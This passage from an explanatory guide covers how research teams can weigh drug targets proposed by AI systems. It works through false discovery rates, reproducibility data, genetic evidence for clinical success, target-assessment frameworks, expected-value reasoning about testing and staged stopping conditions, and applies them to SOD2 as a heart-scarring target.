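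### The chance that a positive result is true

Three numbers determine how far a positive result should persuade a team. The prior is the chance that the claim was true before the test. Power is the chance that the test gives a positive result if the claim is true, and the false-positive rate is the chance that it does so if the claim is false. Then:

chance the claim is true = (power × prior) ÷ (power × prior + false-positive rate × (1 − prior))

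John Ioannidis made this reasoning famous in his 2005 paper *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. Suppose a team tests 1,000 claims and 100 of them are true, so the prior is 10 per cent. With 80 per cent power, 80 of the true claims test positive. With a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, 45 of the 900 false claims also test positive. So 80 of the 125 positive results, or 64 per cent, are true.

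*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* calls the other 36 per cent the false discovery rate. It is much higher than 5 per cent because false claims outnumbered true ones nine to one before testing.

| Tests passed | True claims left, of 100 | False claims left, of 900 | Chance a surviving claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Two independent tests | 64 | About 2 | 97% |
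| A wide search | 80 | 270 | 23% |
| A wide search, then one independent test | 64 | About 14 | 83% |

The wide search has a false-positive rate of 30 per cent. A system can easily reach that rate, since seven independent tests at the 0.05 threshold give a 30 per cent chance of at least one false positive. One proper test on data not used in the search removes most of these false positives. This test was not done for CDO1.

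The 97 per cent figure is correct only if a false claim that passed the first test has just the usual 5 per cent chance of passing the second. The chance is higher if the two tests share an error. For example, many laboratories detect proteins with antibodies, and an antibody may stick to the wrong protein in both tests. Blades, Biddle and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable solutions to address antibody validation failures*, cite an estimate that experiments with poorly validated antibodies waste over $1 billion a year in the United States.

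Suppose 20 of the 45 false claims passed the first test because of a bad antibody. If the second test uses the same antibody, all 20 will pass again, along with about one of the other 25. The chance that a surviving claim is true is then 75 per cent instead of 97 per cent. If somebody just reruns the same code on the same data, every claim that passed the first time passes again, and the chance stays at 64 per cent.

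Statisticians have disputed Ioannidis's conclusion more than the formula. Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agree that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they object that his model gives studies so little weight that even combining many of them can provide only modest evidence, which makes his pessimistic conclusion partly circular. The simple version used here has a related weakness because it treats p-values of 0.049 and 0.000001 as equally strong evidence. A team that has the exact p-value from a well-designed test should use it.

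### Choosing a prior

The prior, meaning the probability that a claim is true before it is tested, matters at least as much as the test. With the same power and false-positive rate, a single positive result makes a claim 14 per cent likely to be true if the prior was 1 per cent, and 87 per cent likely if it was 30 per cent. None of the cases described so far gives a prior for targets proposed by AI research systems, so a team has to start from the record of similar claims made by people.

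Early genetics research suggests a low starting estimate of the chance that a reported link between a gene and a disease is real. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* cites a survey of 600 reported links between gene variants and common diseases. Of the 166 studied at least three times, only six held up consistently. Much larger studies have since made genetic links more reliable, but an AI system that searches a small dataset for any gene linked with a disease works much as those early researchers did.

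Begley and Ellis (2012) report in *Raise standards for preclinical cancer research* that scientists at Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark cancer papers over a decade and succeeded with six. When a result could not be confirmed, the company tried to contact the original authors. It exchanged materials with them and repeated experiments under their direction, occasionally in their own laboratories. These checks make a simple mistake by Amgen's staff a less likely explanation for most of the failures.

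The company deliberately chose papers that reported something completely new, so 11 per cent is a poor estimate for cancer research in general. It may be a better guide to AI-generated findings, which people also tend to pick because they look new. A team at Bayer could validate about a quarter of published findings well enough to continue, and the Reproducibility Project's figure was 46 per cent. Some papers may appear in both companies' samples.

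In the six papers whose findings were reproduced, the researchers had paid close attention to controls, materials and bias, and had described all their data. The papers whose findings were not reproduced often presented a single experiment, and the people analysing the data usually knew which samples had received the treatment. A team can look for the same signs in the papers an AI system cites.

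Begley and Ellis also found that some of the failed papers had led to hundreds of others, which built on the original claim without testing it. A system that reads 1,500 papers could easily wrongly count these later papers as broad support. When a claim seems to have many sources, a team should count how many of them tested it.

Ten per cent is a reasonable prior for a target that comes from a data search alone. A team can raise it for specific reasons, such as an earlier experiment in which changing the gene changed the disease. A convincing explanation from the AI system is not a good reason, because language models can write one for almost any gene.

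### Success in clinical trials

A true claim about biology can still lead to a failed drug. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that only about 10 per cent of the programmes that start clinical trials end in an approved drug. All the drugs in those programmes had shown some sign of working in cells or animals. *Advancing drug discovery using the power of the human genome* reports that 51 per cent of phase II trials run between 2005 and 2015 missed their main goal. Of the AstraZeneca projects that closed in the later part of phase II, 88 per cent closed because the drug lacked efficacy.

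Human genetics is one of the few kinds of evidence known to be associated with better odds of a drug being approved. Minikel and colleagues matched 29,476 pairs of drug target and disease with 81,939 links between genes and human traits. They counted a pair as having genetic support if variants in the target's gene were linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Programmes with that support were 2.6 times as likely to get from phase I to approval as those without it.

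A team can convert this ratio of probabilities directly into success rates. About 7 per cent of the programmes that reached trials had genetic support. If 10 per cent of all programmes succeed, the success rate must be about 9 per cent without genetic support and 23 per cent with it, so more than three in four genetically supported programmes still fail.

The advantage rose to 3.7 for Mendelian diseases, in which a fault in one gene causes the disease. Researchers are usually sure which gene is responsible in those cases, whereas a variant linked to a common disease may affect any of several neighbouring genes. The size of the variant's effect made no significant difference to the advantage. A variant that changes the risk of disease by 2 per cent can still point to a good target, because a drug may alter the protein far more than the variant does.

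Other analyses also find a benefit from genetic evidence, but its size varies. *Assessing drug target suitability using TargetMine* cites AstraZeneca's finding that 73 per cent of phase II projects with a genetic link were active or successful, compared with 43 per cent of those without one. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found that genetic evidence more than doubled the approval rate when the causal gene was clear.

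Most of these comparisons are retrospective. In most cases in Minikel and colleagues' data, researchers discovered the genetic support only after the target was chosen, so the comparison doesn't show how well a company would do if it used genetics to pick targets. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this objection to the earlier studies. King and colleagues partly answer it, because in their data the advantage for Mendelian diseases also predicted later successes.

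Outsiders have also struggled to check the 2.6 figure, which relies on a commercial database of drug programmes. *ct-validation*, published in October 2026, provides free software that repeats this kind of comparison and lets users swap in public data on trials or genetics. A company could use it to test whether an AI system's target rankings predict success better than the genetic evidence alone.

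The figure also applies only to targets that somebody had already chosen for trials. It says much less about a gene fresh from a data search, as type 2 diabetes shows:

| Genetic evidence | Genes | Targets of approved diabetes drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare diabetes caused by one gene | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| Population studies only, before 2020 | 217 | 1 (0.5%) |
| Population studies only, since 2020 | 645 | 2 (0.3%) |

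Some of the other genes may become targets later, since the average delay from a genetic discovery to a first trial has been 13 years. Even so, a gene's link to diabetes is a very weak reason to start a programme.

### What a programme needs besides a true finding

Two widely used sets of questions cover the rest of the decision. *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) describes one of them, the "5R" framework, which AstraZeneca drew up after reviewing its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. The five Rs are the right target, patient, tissue, safety and commercial potential. The company adds a sixth factor, the right culture, which helps people make decisions based on the evidence.

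The GOT-IT recommendations are for academic researchers, who often discover a target but rarely develop the drug. According to the Berlin Institute of Health's *When does it make sense to develop a new therapeutic agent?* (2020), the GOT-IT team followed eleven drug projects in Germany and interviewed scientists and people in industry. The team had hoped to write short general rules but found that every project was different, so it wrote sets of questions instead. In *Contemporary Molecular Analyses of Malignant Tumors for Precision Treatment*, Chang, Tseng and colleagues (2021) list the topics as the link between target and disease, safety, microbial targets, strategic issues and technical feasibility. The microbial questions apply only to drugs against infections.

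This table combines the two frameworks for a human target. Direction of effect has its own row because it is easy to overlook. Even Minikel and colleagues had to ignore it because most genetic databases don't record it.

| Question | Useful evidence | How a true finding can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Does the target help cause the disease in people? | Inherited variants; effects of existing drugs | The change in the target is a result of the disease |
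| Should a drug raise or lower its activity? | Variants that raise it and variants that lower it, with opposite effects on risk | The disease needs more activity, but chemists can only block the protein |
| Is it safe to alter? | Health of people born with unusually high or low activity; animals without the gene | Healthy organs depend on the target |
| Can a drug reach it? | A molecule that binds to the protein and gets into the right tissue | The protein has no suitable binding site, or the drug never gets there |
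| Can anyone measure the drug's action? | A marker that changes within days or weeks | A trial fails and nobody knows whether the drug acted on the target |
| Do patients need it? | Results and side effects of current treatments | A cheap existing drug works as well |
| Who else is working on it? | Trial registries, patents, company announcements | A rival is five years ahead |

A team can answer the last two questions in a few days, long before it knows whether the finding is true. The question about a marker is also worth addressing early, because without a marker even a successful trial may leave the target unproven, as could happen with rentosertib. GOT-IT's *Guidelines on Target Assessment for Innovative Therapeutics* offers an online tool that helps a team order the questions for its own project.

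The choice of patients matters as well as the choice of disease. *Clinical protein science in translational medicine targeting malignant melanoma* describes the "right patient" as the group in which the drug is likely to work best. A target may drive the disease in only a fifth of patients, so a trial that enrols everybody could miss a real benefit to that group.

AstraZeneca reports good results from its framework. According to *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018), the share of its drug candidates that got from selection to the end of phase III rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016. The company had been doing worse than the industry average, so some of the rise could be a return to normal. *Six decades of evidence* points out that AstraZeneca had also changed its laboratory models, safety tests and selection of patients,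 so nobody can credit the improvement to any one part of its approach.

The result may also apply less well to AI-generated targets. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) notes that AstraZeneca's figures come from well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and calls new biology the more telling test. Few people have studied the targets that AI systems tend to propose, so a team will have less evidence to answer the questions with.

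Commercial potential is the hardest part to judge early. *Traversing the Valley of Death for nanotechnology-based natural products* attributes about 22 per cent of late-stage trial failures to commercial or strategic reasons. But it also reports AstraZeneca's concern that companies can rely too much on sales forecasts, which may be wrong by the time a drug reaches the market. A forecast for a drug that is ten years away is useful for ruling out a hopeless market but is not reliable enough for choosing between two promising ones.

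### What a test is worth

The two parts of the decision come together in an expected value, which is the average result if a team could make the same bet many times. Take invented figures. A programme gains 20 if the target is real and loses 10 if it isn't, and the team puts the chance that it is real at 30 per cent. Starting the programme now is worth:

0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10 = −1

The team should therefore not start, which is worth 0. The gain of 20 must be an average that includes failures, because most drugs against real targets fail. For example, a one-in-four chance of gaining 110 and a three-in-four chance of losing 10 average out to a gain of 20.

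Now suppose the team can first run a test that costs 1, detects 80 per cent of real targets and wrongly passes 5 per cent of the others. The team will start the programme only if the result is positive.

1. The target is real and passes in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of cases. Each gains 20, which contributes 4.8.
2. The target isn't real but passes anyway in 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5 per cent of cases. Each loses 10, which takes away 0.35.
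3. In the other 72.5 per cent of cases the team stops and loses only the cost of the test.
4. The total is 4.8 − 0.35 − 1 = 3.45.

With the test, a programme that was not worth starting has an expected value of 3.45. The team could pay up to 4.45 for the test before doing nothing became the better choice. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding bad programmes, so the test's false-positive rate matters a great deal. If the test shares an error with the original analysis and passes 30 per cent of false targets, the expected value falls to 1.7.

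The best choice changes with the starting chance:

| Chance the target is real | Start now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −8.5 | −0.7 | Do neither |
| 30% | −1 | 3.45 | Test |
| 50% | 5 | 6.75 | Test |
| 80% | 14 | 13 | Start |

With these figures, testing is the best choice when the chance that the target is real is between about 9 and 63 per cent. Below that range, too few targets are real for the test to pay for itself. At 80 per cent, the test can't change the decision. A negative result would still leave a 46 per cent chance that the target was real, and the programme is worth starting at anything above one in three, so the team would pay 1 for the test and start the programme anyway.

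Testing first can also be wasteful when the next step is cheap and easy to reverse. Suppose a follow-up experiment gains 2 if the finding is true and loses 0.2 if it is false. If the finding has a 30 per cent chance of being true, running the follow-up at once has an expected value of 0.46. Paying 1 for a test beforehand would instead give an expected loss of about 0.53. The follow-up is itself a good test, so the team should run it.

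A costly delay can have the same effect. At a 50 per cent chance, testing first is worth 6.75 and starting now is worth 5. If the test takes a year and a competitor's progress reduces the possible gain from 20 to 15, testing is worth only 4.75, so the team should start. At a 30 per cent chance, testing is still clearly better with the same delay, worth 2.25 compared with −1 for starting now. When a target is uncertain, the delay would have to be very expensive to justify skipping the test, even though teams often feel pressure to hurry. A team can also start the cheapest part of the programme while the test runs, which removes some of the delay without committing the full cost.

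These calculations treat all losses as money or time, so they don't justify giving patients a poorly tested drug because a rival is close. The inputs are also guesses, so a team should try a range of them. If testing remains the best choice at both 15 and 50 per cent, the team doesn't need to agree on the exact figure.

### Stages and stopping conditions

A programme can include many tests, and their order affects the cost. Suppose one test costs 1 and has a 30 per cent chance of ending the project, while another costs 10 and has a 60 per cent chance. If the team runs the cheap test first, it needs the expensive one only 70 per cent of the time, so the average cost is 8. In the opposite order, the average cost is 10.4. In general, a team should start with the test that has the greatest chance of ending the project per pound spent.

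Before each stage, the team also needs to write down the result that would end the project. Otherwise people who have spent a year on a target will find reasons to continue. The condition should include a number and a deadline, such as "stop if collagen falls by less than 20 per cent in cells from six donors by June". "Stop if the drug doesn't look promising" is too vague to enforce. Someone with no stake in the finding should judge whether the result meets the condition.

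A programme can have a high total score and still have a flaw that should stop it. *Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* (2026), which concerns drugs for a large family of cell receptors, scores each programme 0, 1 or 2 on five weighted measures and advances it if the total is at least 75 out of 100. On the total alone, a programme with a zero on a measure worth 20 per cent and full marks on the rest would score 80 and advance. The framework therefore checks certain measures first and stops any programme that scores zero on one of them. A target that is unsafe to alter should fail in the same way, however strong the genetic evidence for it.

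Some results will be inconclusive. A study that finds no effect may have been too small to detect one, as with Maria's first 384 reactions. The team should decide beforehand how many times it will repeat an inconclusive test, and stop the project if the last repeat is also inconclusive. One repeat with a larger sample is usually a fair limit.

Each stage tests only part of the case for the target, so passing one shouldn't create too much confidence. If five stages remain and the target has an 80 per cent chance of passing each, given that it passed the ones before, its chance of passing all five is about 33 per cent.

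### Applying the rule to SOD2

Kosmos's claim that higher SOD2 levels protect the heart against scarring is a good case for this rule, because the main calculation has already held up in a human re-analysis. That re-analysis used the same data, so it is a check on the first test, not a second test. The times and thresholds below are examples that a team would adjust with help from heart specialists.

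| Stage | Test | Continue only if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Desk review, one week | Search for earlier attempts to raise SOD2, and ask about unpublished results | No well-designed study has already shown that it doesn't help |
| 2. New genetic data, two months | Repeat the analysis with protein levels and heart scans from different people, including colocalisation | Higher SOD2 still goes with lower T1, the 95 per cent interval excludes zero, and the chance of a shared variant is at least 80 per cent |
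| 3. Patient outcomes, two months | Check whether the same variants lower the risk of a specific heart disease | The risk falls, and the interval excludes zero |
| 4. Human heart cells, six months | Raise SOD2 inside the cells and, separately, in the fluid around them | Collagen falls by at least 20 per cent in cells from six donors |
| 5. Feasibility, one year | Try to raise SOD2 in heart tissue with a possible treatment | SOD2 rises by the amount that worked in the cells, and a marker can show it in a living patient |
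| 6. Animals, one year or more | Start treatment after scarring has begun | Scarring falls without serious harm |

Stage 2 comes early because it is cheap and could end the project. It replaces the failed colocalisation run and avoids the bias that can arise when both measurements come from the same people. Reddy and colleagues' manuscript might already provide this evidence if their data come from a different group, so the team should read it before paying for anything.

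Stage 3 is needed because a lower T1 doesn't always mean less scarring. The team also has to name the disease the drug would treat, and T1 is only a measurement. Minikel and colleagues counted genetic support only when the genetic trait closely matched the disease, so T1 alone doesn't justify applying their 2.6-fold advantage to SOD2. If the available studies include too few patients to detect a useful effect, the team would treat the result as inconclusive and wait for a larger study.

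The direction of effect is a serious obstacle because a drug would have to increase SOD2. There are at least two ways to try. If SOD2 in the blood protects the heart, a company could inject the enzyme. If the blood level merely reflects how much SOD2 the heart cells contain, the injected enzyme might never get to where it is needed, and the treatment would have to make the cells produce more. Stage 4 therefore tests the two ideas separately.

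The earlier mouse studies and the 2023 correlation in people justify a prior above 10 per cent. If a team settles on 30 per cent and accepts the invented costs and gains above, it should pay for a test before starting a drug programme. The first three stages need mainly a computer and access to data, so a small group could finish them in a little over four months. Edison's collaborators may have results from the laboratory experiments they announced in 2025, which could make stage 4 unnecessary or end the project before the team reaches it. If colocalisation with complete data gives a low chance of a shared variant, the team should drop SOD2, however well the idea fits the mouse studies.
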